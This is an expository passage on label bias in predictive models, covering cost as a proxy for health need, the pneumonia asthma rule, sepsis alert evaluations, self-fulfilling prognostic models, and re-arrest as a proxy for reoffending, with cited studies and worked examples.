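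The doubling is relative to the researchers' own cost model, trained on one hospital's patients. The commercial product was trained on national data, and 17.7% of the patients above its cut-off were Black, so replacing it might make a smaller difference. In a programme with a fixed number of places, a better target gives more places to sicker people, but some patients who would have qualified under the old score lose theirs. For such a programme, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) therefore go too far in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use such software, when they write that retrained models "just work better, for everyone".

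The 2019 team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, the source of the widely reported "84% reduction in bias".

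The improvement is good evidence that the label caused most of the problem, because the team changed nothing else in the model. It is weaker evidence that the new label would make patients' lives better. Some improvement was to be expected, since the new label included health and the team judged the result by a measure of health. The team also tested the change on past data, and the company had not yet built it into a product that hospitals used.

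### How much the doctors corrected

The score does not determine every enrolment decision, as Optum noted in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces from a 2019 news report. The company confirmed the numerical result but called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". It said the cost model was only one of several elements in selecting patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise.

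Of the yearly records that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, 1.3% were for patients enrolled in the programme. The researchers compared those patients with the ones that other rules would have chosen for the same number of places.

| Rule for filling the places | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
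| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Actual enrolment was almost the same as a random draw. If doctors had been good at spotting the sicker patients within each band of scores, it would have looked more like the third row than the second. The researchers write that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant, so doctors may have corrected none of it.

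Enrolment also depended on which clinic a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home, and other factors that the data did not capture, so the comparison does not test doctors' judgment alone. Still, it does not support the idea that their expertise made the choice of target unimportant.

### The case for predicting cost

Cost has practical advantages. Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019) that it sums up many health needs in one number, exists in many data sets, and needs no cleaning. Health, by contrast, has no single agreed measure. Cost was also the industry's standard. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies used similar models.

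The budget argument is stronger. Care management is meant partly to save money, and the patients with the largest future bills might offer the largest savings. *Challenges in predicting future high-cost patients for care management interventions* (2023) describes how Medicare's "value-based" contracts reward providers for reducing expensive care such as hospital stays, and the programmes that reduce it are costly to run.

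Obermeyer and colleagues reply that these programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. So if the aim is to save money, avoidable cost is a better target than total cost. In their experiment, the patients ranked highest on predicted avoidable cost accounted for 21.5% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for those ranked highest on predicted total cost and 18.2% for those ranked highest on predicted chronic conditions. A hospital that cared only about preventing expensive emergencies would therefore have lost very little by predicting health instead of total cost.

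This answers the budget argument fairly well, but it does not show which patients benefit most, because neither cost nor the number of chronic conditions measures benefit directly. Someone with many conditions may be too ill for extra appointments to help much, while the same appointments may make a large difference for someone with fewer. Finding out would require evidence, such as a randomised trial, of how the programme changed outcomes for different kinds of patients.

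Hospitals were using the score to decide who needed extra care, but UnitedHealth defended the cost model as "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported. This is true, and it would be a sufficient defence if a hospital wanted to forecast next year's bills, because Y and Y* would then be the same. The *Playbook* illustrates how a buyer might lose track of the difference between cost and need. In its example, an employee asks the head of a population health team what their "risk engine" predicts, and the answer is "risk". The employee has to read the developer's promotional material closely to learn that it predicts a year's medical spending.

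### Whether a count of chronic conditions measures need

A chronic condition enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor who diagnoses and codes it, so the same barriers that lower spending could also lower the count of conditions. The same problem applies to the laboratory results and blood pressure readings, because clinics can only collect these from people who turn up. The *Playbook* describes the health measures in the 2019 study as far less biased than cost, but not free of bias. It also lists diagnosis codes as a high-risk label for models that predict the onset of disease, since the chance that a code is entered varies with the quality of the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance.

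Other parts of the medical record appear to have similar gaps. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) reports that Black patients' family histories of disease were more often incomplete. A model that used these histories without accounting for race underestimated Black patients' risk, and adding race improved its calibration. This helped because the fault was in a feature, whereas in the cost example it is in the label.

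If doctors miss more conditions in Black patients than in White patients, the true difference at the 97th percentile is larger than 4.8 conditions against 3.8, and the study understates the bias in the cost score. Diagnostic error could explain the finding away only if Black patients' records contained too many conditions. More frequent emergency visits might add some diagnoses, but it is hard to see how they could raise blood sugar. The best reason to trust the result is that several measures with different weaknesses agree.

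Under-diagnosis matters more for the repair, because a model trained to predict recorded chronic conditions would still score people with undiagnosed illnesses too low. It would probably be a clear improvement on a model trained to predict cost, but the 84% figure cannot show how much bias remains, because it also relies on recorded conditions.

Later research on these data has the same limitation. Mhasawade and colleagues assumed that chronic conditions were an unbiased measure of health, and they note that their approach needs at least one unbiased proxy to reveal a biased one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method for picking the least biased label using only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. It chose between total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions, so it could not have found a better measure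 of need that nobody had recorded. (*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine which features a model should include.)

### Cost-based scores since 2019

In response to the study, New York's health commissioner and its financial services superintendent wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019, asking it to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it. Two US senators also wrote to major insurers. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to a Senate committee, Obermeyer (2024) said he believed the senators' letters had had a great impact. But he also said that many of the biased models his team had studied were still in use, and that many developers still described cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He proposed that public programmes refuse to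 pay for products described this way.

Baird (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, reports that the consulting firm Milliman tested two of its own models on a 5% sample of Medicare patients and found "no indication of racial bias". How reassuring this is depends on which outcome the test used, because Impact Pro would have passed a test that compared predicted with actual costs.

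Resource use also stands in for need in emergency departments. Nearly all US emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgment of urgency with a prediction of how many resources the patient will use. The *Playbook* describes work in which emergency doctors and nurses at a large medical centre listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss. The index was much better at catching those conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

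Cost remains a common target. *Machine learning evaluation of racial and ethnic inclusion* (2026) notes that many Medicare drug plans have adopted predictive models and cost-based rules to decide which members may get help managing their medications, with unclear effects on equity. *Charlson comorbidity health analytics* (2026) describes a tool that uses patients' illnesses to predict hospital stays, repeated stays and costs. Illness is an input to this tool rather than its target, though hospital stays are closer than costs to what care management tries to prevent.

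The formula that sets Medicare's payments to private insurers also predicts spending, according to *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute. The formula uses demographic details and diagnoses, and is fitted to past spending in traditional Medicare. Cost is a more natural target here because the purpose is to decide how much an insurer should be paid. But past spending reflects the care patients got, which may be less than they needed.

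In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule on software and other tools that support decisions about patient care. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits discrimination through these tools and requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify those with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. This duty to identify tools does not cover what they predict. It could apply to Impact Pro, which used age and sex, but an organisation that looked for racial bias by checking whether race was an input would find none.

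Organisations had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology reported that HHS's enforcement plans had become less clear because the department was changing its priorities, had removed several online compliance resources, and was going through a major reorganisation. HHS (2026) announced in June that a court had struck down parts of the 2024 rule concerning gender identity, but that the rule's core protections remained in force.

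The following month, HHS (2026) ended "disparate-impact" liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that those regulations had covered conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as intentional discrimination. The change matters for cost-based scores because a developer can leave out race, intend no discrimination, and still produce a score under which Black patients must be sicker than White patients to get the same help.

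## Outcomes already changed by treatment

Medical spending was a poor label because it measured something other than health. Death is much closer to what doctors care about, and hospitals record it reliably. But whether a patient dies depends on both the illness and the treatment. A model trained on such outcomes predicts how patients fare under the care hospitals gave in the past, which can mislead anyone who uses the prediction to decide what care to give next.

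### A rule about asthma

In the 1990s, a project based in Pittsburgh looked for pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. Pneumonia led to over 900,000 US hospital admissions in 1987 and cost more than $3 billion, according to *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). Treating mild cases at home would be cheaper and usually more comfortable. One of the project's data sets was the file of 14,199 patients described earlier, in which a heart rate of 0 could stand for a normal one.

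The researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die. One was a neural network, whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Another learned rules that anyone could read, of the form "if these facts hold, predict low risk". In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that this second model learned an unexpected rule, which predicted that pneumonia patients who also had asthma were less likely to die than the others.

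The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but when they thought about the rule, they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals had probably admitted most asthmatics with pneumonia at once, possibly straight into intensive care, and treated them so effectively that they died less often than other patients. People with asthma may also notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner.

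Caruana and colleagues state as fact that these patients usually went directly to intensive care, but neither account gives figures. It matters how much of the effect came from intensive care and how much from seeking help early, because an asthmatic patient who is sent home still benefits from having come in early but loses the benefit of intensive care. In either case, a hospital that used the model to choose patients for home treatment might have sent home some of those who most needed to be admitted.

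The neural network was the most accurate model. On one data set its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features. On the 14,199 patients, its lead was only about 0.02. The team still decided the network was too risky to use on patients.

The researchers were sure that the network had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to deal with that, such as retraining it without asthmatics. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could see the weight and change it.

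Both AUC figures measure how well a model predicted deaths under past care, and some of the network's lead may have come from learning more patterns like the asthma one. Nobody knows which model would have been better at predicting deaths among patients at home, so it is unclear whether this decision gave up accuracy for safety, as it is often described. Even by the usual measure, the choice made little difference on the 14,199 patients. Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods by the share of patients predicted to survive who had in fact died, and the error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

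### The outcome under each decision

Statisticians describe this problem using potential outcomes, which are the results that a patient would have under each possible decision. Let Y₀ be the outcome if doctors send a patient home and Y₁ the outcome if they provide intensive care, with 1 for death and 0 for survival. Let T be 1 if the doctors chose intensive care and 0 if they chose home. The recorded label is then

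Y = T × Y₁ + (1 − T) × Y₀

Each patient has two potential outcomes, but only one of them ever happens. A doctor who is thinking of sending someone home wants to know Y₀, so here Y* = Y₀. The model learns the average label among similar patients, which is a mixture:

E[Y | X] = P(T = 1 | X) × E[Y₁ | X, T = 1] + P(T = 0 | X) × E[Y₀ | X, T = 0]

If doctors gave nearly all patients of a certain kind intensive care, the first term makes up almost the whole prediction.

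In a hypothetical hospital system, doctors have treated 2,000 asthmatics with pneumonia and put 95% of them in intensive care. Their death rate is 25% if they go home and 6% if they receive intensive care.

| Asthmatics | Patients | Death rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| In intensive care | 1,900 | 6% | 114 |
| At home | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| All | 2,000 | 7% | 139 |

If 11% of the other patients die, a model trained on these records learns that asthmatics are at lower risk. Held-out records would show the same pattern, because doctors treated the asthmatics in them the same way. But if the hospitals used the model to send the next 2,000 asthmatics home, 500 of them would die instead of 139.

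The intervention effect in this example is the drop in the risk of death from 25% to 6%. A hospital with few intensive care beds would want to estimate that drop, E[Y₀ − Y₁ | X], for each kind of patient, because it can't tell from either risk alone who would benefit from a bed. Intensive care would not help a patient whose risk of death is 40% with or without it, but it would lower each asthmatic's risk by 19 percentage points.

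The 7% figure is still right for some purposes. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that wants to set prices and put money aside for the care of patients who survive. The insurer needs to know how many asthmatics die under the care they usually get, so Y and Y* are the same. A model that corrected for the effect of treatment would make the insurer's forecasts worse. This holds only while hospitals keep treating asthmatics as they do now.

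### When doctors choose whom to treat

Doctors try to send home the patients who are least ill, so the hospitals can't reliably avoid the problem by looking only at the asthmatics who went home. That approach would work in the table above only because the 100 patients at home had the same underlying risk as the rest.

Suppose the doctors sent home the 100 mildest cases, whose risk of dying at home was only 5%, and that the average risk at home for all 2,000 patients was still 25%. Five of the 100 patients at home would die, compared with 114 of the 1,900 in intensive care. Going home would now look slightly safer than intensive care, at 5% against 6%, even though sending everyone home would lead to 500 deaths. This is confounding, because severity influenced both the doctors' decision and the outcome.

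If the files contain a good measure of severity, researchers can compare equally ill patients and estimate the risk at home, provided two conditions hold. First, among patients with the same recorded features, the doctors' choice must be unrelated to how the patients would have fared at home. Second, there must be some patients at home for each combination of features. The first condition fails if doctors relied on something they didn't record, such as how a patient looked, and no test on the same records can rule this out.

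The Pittsburgh data failed the second condition completely because all 14,199 people in the file were hospital patients. This is a case of selective labels. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), which describes the rule-learning program, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues acknowledged that any model trained on this file assumes that patients with a very low death rate in hospital would not die more often at home. The asthma rule shows how that assumption can fail.

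The clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled "low risk" to die, so the program penalized missed deaths much more heavily than unnecessary admissions. One resulting set of rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and only 15 of them had died. But all 1,521 had been in hospital, so the 1% death rate is for patients who received hospital care. The team planned to check the chosen model on data from another study, which included patients treated at home.

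A randomised trial would solve both problems, because chance would decide who was sent home. Cooper and colleagues recommended validating the predictions this way if possible. But Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better training data, and few doctors would agree to send severe asthmatics home at random.

### A model that doctors can read and edit

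Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data on the 14,199 patients using the additive model introduced earlier, whose terms add up to the log-odds of death. Their program first fits the single-feature curves, then searches for pairs of features that explain some of what the curves missed. The final model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 features.

A pair term can be drawn as a heat map, so people can still read it. In the heat map for age and cancer, for example, cancer adds the most risk for the youngest patients. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age as expected.

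The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two less readable methods. The differences are small, but they suggest that making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on this data set. Caruana writes that the model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

The new model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but this time the researchers could see it in a graph. They say an expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the model's predictions overall.

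If an expert deletes the asthma term after training, the other terms stay as they were. Caruana says that removing asthma from the data before training, by contrast, does not solve the problem. A program that cannot use asthma may find the same pattern through related features, such as wheezing, which was also one of the 46.

The graphs also showed lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana adds heart disease. The researchers suspected these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation before editing those terms. The rules from the 1990s had not revealed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which supports the decision not to use the neural network. The team had feared the data contained other patterns like the asthma one, and it probably did. Caruana believes the network had learned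 them too, although nobody could check at the time.

### What an expert can miss

Someone who decides to edit a term must still choose its new value. In the invented example, the log-odds of death are about −2.1 for other patients (11%) and −2.6 for asthmatics in the records (7%), so, all else equal, the model learns an asthma term of about −0.5. For asthmatics at home, the log-odds would be −1.1 (25%), so a doctor deciding whether to send one home needs a term of about +1.0. Deleting the term sets it to 0, and the model then predicts a risk of 11% for asthmatics, less than half their true risk at home.

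An expert would have to get the +1.0 from another source, such as a trial, other hospitals or clinical experience. The corrected model would be worse at predicting the deaths in the held-out records, so a team that judged every change by held-out AUC would undo the correction.

The asthma pattern was also unusually easy to notice, because treatment had made a known danger look protective. Suppose that people with diabetes have a 30% risk of death if they stay at home and a 15% risk if they are treated in hospital, and that nearly all of them have been treated in hospital. The model learns a risk of about 15%, compared with 11% for others. A doctor who checks the graph sees that diabetes raises the risk, as expected, and has no reason to suspect that the risk at home is twice as high.

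The real model may contain errors of this sort that look plausible. Its curve for age had a small jump at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, in a way that raises their death rate, though they say the jump could also be an artefact. If the first explanation is right, part of the higher risk that the model links to old age comes from the care old people get, and few experts would question the curve because they would expect risk to rise with age.

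Large models are also harder to inspect. The same researchers built a model of which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. In the paper, they examined only the six terms that added most to the predicted risk of each of three patients. This can explain a particular prediction but may miss an error that affects other patients.

### Sepsis alerts and doctors' suspicions

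Treatment changed the outcome in the pneumonia data. It can also cause problems as an input to a model, because it reflects what the doctor already thinks. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, sells a model meant to warn hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis. The first version used antibiotics as a feature. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order may add nothing.

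*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested that version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The software produced a new score every 20 minutes. The researchers took each patient's highest score from three periods: the whole stay, the time before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and the time before the first sign that doctors had begun to act. That sign was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness.

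| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The cut-off made so much difference because doctors usually acted before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, they had ordered at least one of the tests or treatments by then. Even an evaluation that stops at the onset of sepsis therefore includes many hours when the staff already suspected it, and before those hours the model did no better than guessing.

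Prediction is also harder early in a stay because less information of any kind is available, so reliance on doctors' orders does not explain the whole drop. The researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 with the earlier cut-off, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model did rely on doctors' suspicions, but much of its weakness may come from how hard it is to predict sepsis early.

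Epic disputed that the model was unhelpful. According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's), a spokesperson said that several organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and had published on its positive impact on patients. Even late alerts could help patients by speeding up treatment that a doctor is only considering, but an AUC of 0.87 for the whole stay is not evidence that they do.

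Epic had already released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only slightly, to 0.80–0.90, when they moved the cut-off to the first sign that a doctor had recognised sepsis. This is a clear improvement, but false alarms were still common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

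Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to staff, so the alerts could not influence what doctors did. Using Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis, they found an AUC of 0.89. This did not fall when they removed scores recorded after the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. But they had dated the onset of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so that cut-off removed little. When they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell to 0.75.

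Measured performance also depends on whether a test counts patients or individual scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when they used each patient's highest score before onset. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted every score separately, which is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift.

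The Sepsis-3 definition requires signs of organ damage together with a suspected infection, and researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues note that their data therefore contained no cases that doctors had failed to treat. A patient whose early antibiotics prevented any organ damage would be labeled as not having sepsis, much as the asthmatics who survived in intensive care counted as low-risk. A model trained on such records could learn not to issue alerts for similar patients.

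### Predictions that bring about their own outcomes

In the examples so far, treatment given before the model was built distorted the records. Once a hospital starts using a model, the model's predictions also change treatment, and therefore the outcomes in later records. In the asthma example, this would eventually expose the mistake, because far more of the "low-risk" patients would die than the model had predicted. In other cases, the change in treatment makes harmful predictions come true.

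van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to keep it for the patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

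Suppose 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 1,000 have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive for six months with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. While everyone gets the treatment, the model's AUC is 0.60. When the patients with fast-growing tumours stop getting it, 200 more people die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71. The model now predicts survival better because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. A team that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

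Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC is a sign of harm. Their proof covers a simple case in which the old policy was to treat everyone or no one, the new policy depends on a single yes/no feature, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Patients treated under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those predicted to do well | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
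| Those predicted to do well | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those predicted to do badly | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those predicted to do badly | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. The last row describes many preventive treatments. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, the model's AUC falls because its predictions have helped prevent heart attacks. A hospital that automatically withdrew or retrained models when their accuracy dropped might abandon a useful one.

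The paper also has a result about calibration. Suppose that the model's prediction f(x) equals the average outcome for patients with features x, both before and after the hospital starts to use it. Then

E[Y | x] before = f(x) = E[Y | x] after

so the average outcome has not changed for any kind of patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for making decisions. That is true if the aim was to improve the recorded outcome, but it goes too far as a general claim. The Pittsburgh project wanted to treat more patients at home without any increase in deaths. A model that stayed calibrated while low-risk patients moved out of hospital would have been a success.

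These results are mathematical, and the researchers supported them with simulations in which harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects. In some settings in the paper's earlier 2023 version, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. Simulations cannot show how often this happens in real hospitals. The paper does mention that doctors use scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook, so the kind of policy it describes exists.

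*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a plausible case where a hospital uses a model to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is expensive and often causes complications, so the hospital might refuse it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If that group included stem-cell transplant recipients, their survival might get worse because they could no longer get ECMO. The technology could also improve enough that it would have saved many of them, but the hospital would have no records to show this.

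*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a 62-year-old man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect at best a very poor recovery, and after talking to his family they withdraw life support. According to the article, this can be a highly reasonable decision. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will ever know, and the records will show one more poor prognosis followed by death. A model trained on those records would learn to make the same prediction with greater confidence.

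A model can be accurate and still do harm, so some researchers now argue for judging models by what happens when people use them. Liu and colleagues propose treating a prediction as part of an intervention, like a new drug or a new policy. The evidence they cite from education is mixed. A data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a randomised trial, while an observational study of Wisconsin's system for identifying students likely to drop out of school suggested little or no effect.

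Even the intervention can be difficult to define. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that a doctor may modify a model's recommendation, and the hospital may then be unable to carry out the treatment the doctor chose. Comparing patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors did not would mix these cases. The paper therefore asks researchers to specify each step from the use of the model, through the doctor's decision and the treatment, to the outcome.

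Withholding a model's recommendations from some patients is one way to keep learning what would happen without it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses this for models that predict hospital readmissions, and notes the ethical problem that some patients would miss a recommended treatment for the sake of better data. The objection is strongest when doctors have good evidence that the treatment helps. If the only evidence is the model's accuracy on past records, nobody yet knows whether patients are better off with the recommendations or without them.

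## Events recorded only when someone looks for them

Hospitals nearly always record deaths, but many other events are recorded only if someone notices them. A stroke appears in a patient's file only if a doctor diagnoses it, and an offence appears on a criminal record only if the police connect it to a person. A model trained with such records as labels learns to predict whether an event will both happen and be detected.

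For a yes/no label, the recorded rate among people with the same features is

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y* = 1 | X) × d + P(Y* = 0 | X) × f

where d is the chance that a real event gets into the records, and f is the chance that the records show an event that never happened. Both can differ between kinds of people. In the earlier example of two equally ill groups, d was 80% for one group and 50% for the other, and f was zero.

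### Strokes, colonoscopies and sinusitis

Emergency departments would like early warning of strokes because the symptoms can be subtle. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) trained a model to predict strokes. They wanted to show what it would learn and did not intend it for hospital use.

The data covered about 200,000 visits to a hospital's emergency department. The features were demographic details and each patient's recorded diagnoses from the previous year, and the label was a diagnosis of stroke in the week of the visit. The model was a logistic regression, so the researchers could see which features raised the predicted risk most. According to Beer's summary in *On the Hazards of Proxies II*, the top predictors included an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, as a doctor would expect, but also accidental injury,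 colonoscopy and sinusitis.

Few doctors would expect a bowel examination or a sinus infection to cause a stroke, but all three are recorded only when a patient sees a doctor. For a stroke to be recorded, the patient has to have symptoms and seek care, and a doctor has to order the right test and make the diagnosis. Someone who sees a doctor about a blocked nose will probably also see one about a hand that goes numb for an hour. A hospital that used this model to decide whom to examine first would tend to favour people who use medical care often over equally ill people who rarely do.

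The odd predictors suggest that some of the predicted risk comes from detection, but they cannot show how much. Everyone in the data had already come to the emergency department, which removes some of the differences in who seeks care. Some of the predictors may also have a medical explanation. An accidental injury, for instance, could be a fall caused by an earlier, undiagnosed stroke.

To measure how often doctors detect strokes, researchers need another way to find the ones doctors missed. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, use the fact that a stroke can be inferred afterwards even if the first doctor misdiagnosed it. They found that doctors in Florida were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often.

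Doubling the share of strokes that doctors miss can reduce the share they record by much less than half. If doctors missed 10% of strokes in other patients and 20% in Black patients, they would record 90% and 80% respectively. A model trained on those diagnoses would underestimate Black patients' risk by about a ninth relative to other patients'. The error could grow if doctors used the model to decide whom to test, because lower scores would lead to fewer tests and therefore fewer recorded strokes in the next training set. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that models can magnify existing errors of human judgment as well as reproduce them.

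### Re-arrest as a label for reoffending

Before a trial, a US judge has to decide whether to release the defendant, and on what conditions. The judge wants to know whether the person will fail to appear in court or commit another crime. More than 60% of the US population lives in places where judges can consult a risk assessment tool, according to a 2019 figure that Liu and colleagues cite. The usual label for committing another crime is whether the police arrest the person again.

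The best-known dispute about these tools concerns COMPAS, which a county in Florida used. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants with no recorded reoffence, the tool had wrongly rated Black people as high-risk more often than White people. Critics replied that the scores were calibrated. The dispute led to extensive research on fairness, but *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that much of this research treated the recorded outcomes as the truth. A tool could pass every fairness test based on re-arrests but still be unfair when judged by actual reoffending.

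Arrests for drug and traffic offences are an especially doubtful proxy for offending, because police find many of these offences by looking for them, and there is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for them. Researchers who check risk tools have therefore turned to arrests for violent crimes, where officers have less discretion. Fogliato and colleagues tested how good a proxy these arrests are, using police reports of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White.

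| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For violent crimes that the police knew about, White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5% of those by White offenders, so the statewide arrest rate was 20 percentage points higher for White offenders.

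Detroit had a similar effect on the figures for Michigan. Across the 16 states, the average gap for simple assault was 6 points, less than half the overall gap of about 13. The share of simple assaults leading to an arrest varied much more between states, from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont.

Fogliato and colleagues then used regression to test whether race still mattered among similar incidents. The odds of arrest were about 27% higher for White offenders than for Black offenders in robberies, but only 3–4% higher in assaults. They do not trust these averages, because the estimates changed with the sample. White offenders were typically more likely than Black offenders to be arrested if the victim was White, but the association was weaker or even reversed if the victim was Black. The researchers conclude that their model, like similar ones in earlier studies, is too simple to isolate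 an effect of race.

Arrest rates are lower in places where more of the offenders are Black, possibly because police put less effort into crimes with Black victims or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. Differences in record-keeping could also contribute. If some police forces don't report incidents that end without an arrest, their arrest rates will look too high. The data also count most Hispanic people as White and don't show which arrests were wrongful.

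### What the gap does to a risk score

Suppose that 40% of the defendants released in each Tennessee city commit one simple assault that the police hear about. At the arrest rates above, the records would show re-arrest rates of 10.4% in Memphis and 21.6% in Nashville. A tool trained on both cities would learn to associate the characteristics more common in Memphis with low risk. Since 89% of the offenders in the Memphis reports were Black, this error would tend to make Black defendants' scores too low, whereas the usual concern is that they are too high.

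The size of the error depends on how often people offend. If each offence leads to an arrest with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one arrest after k offences is

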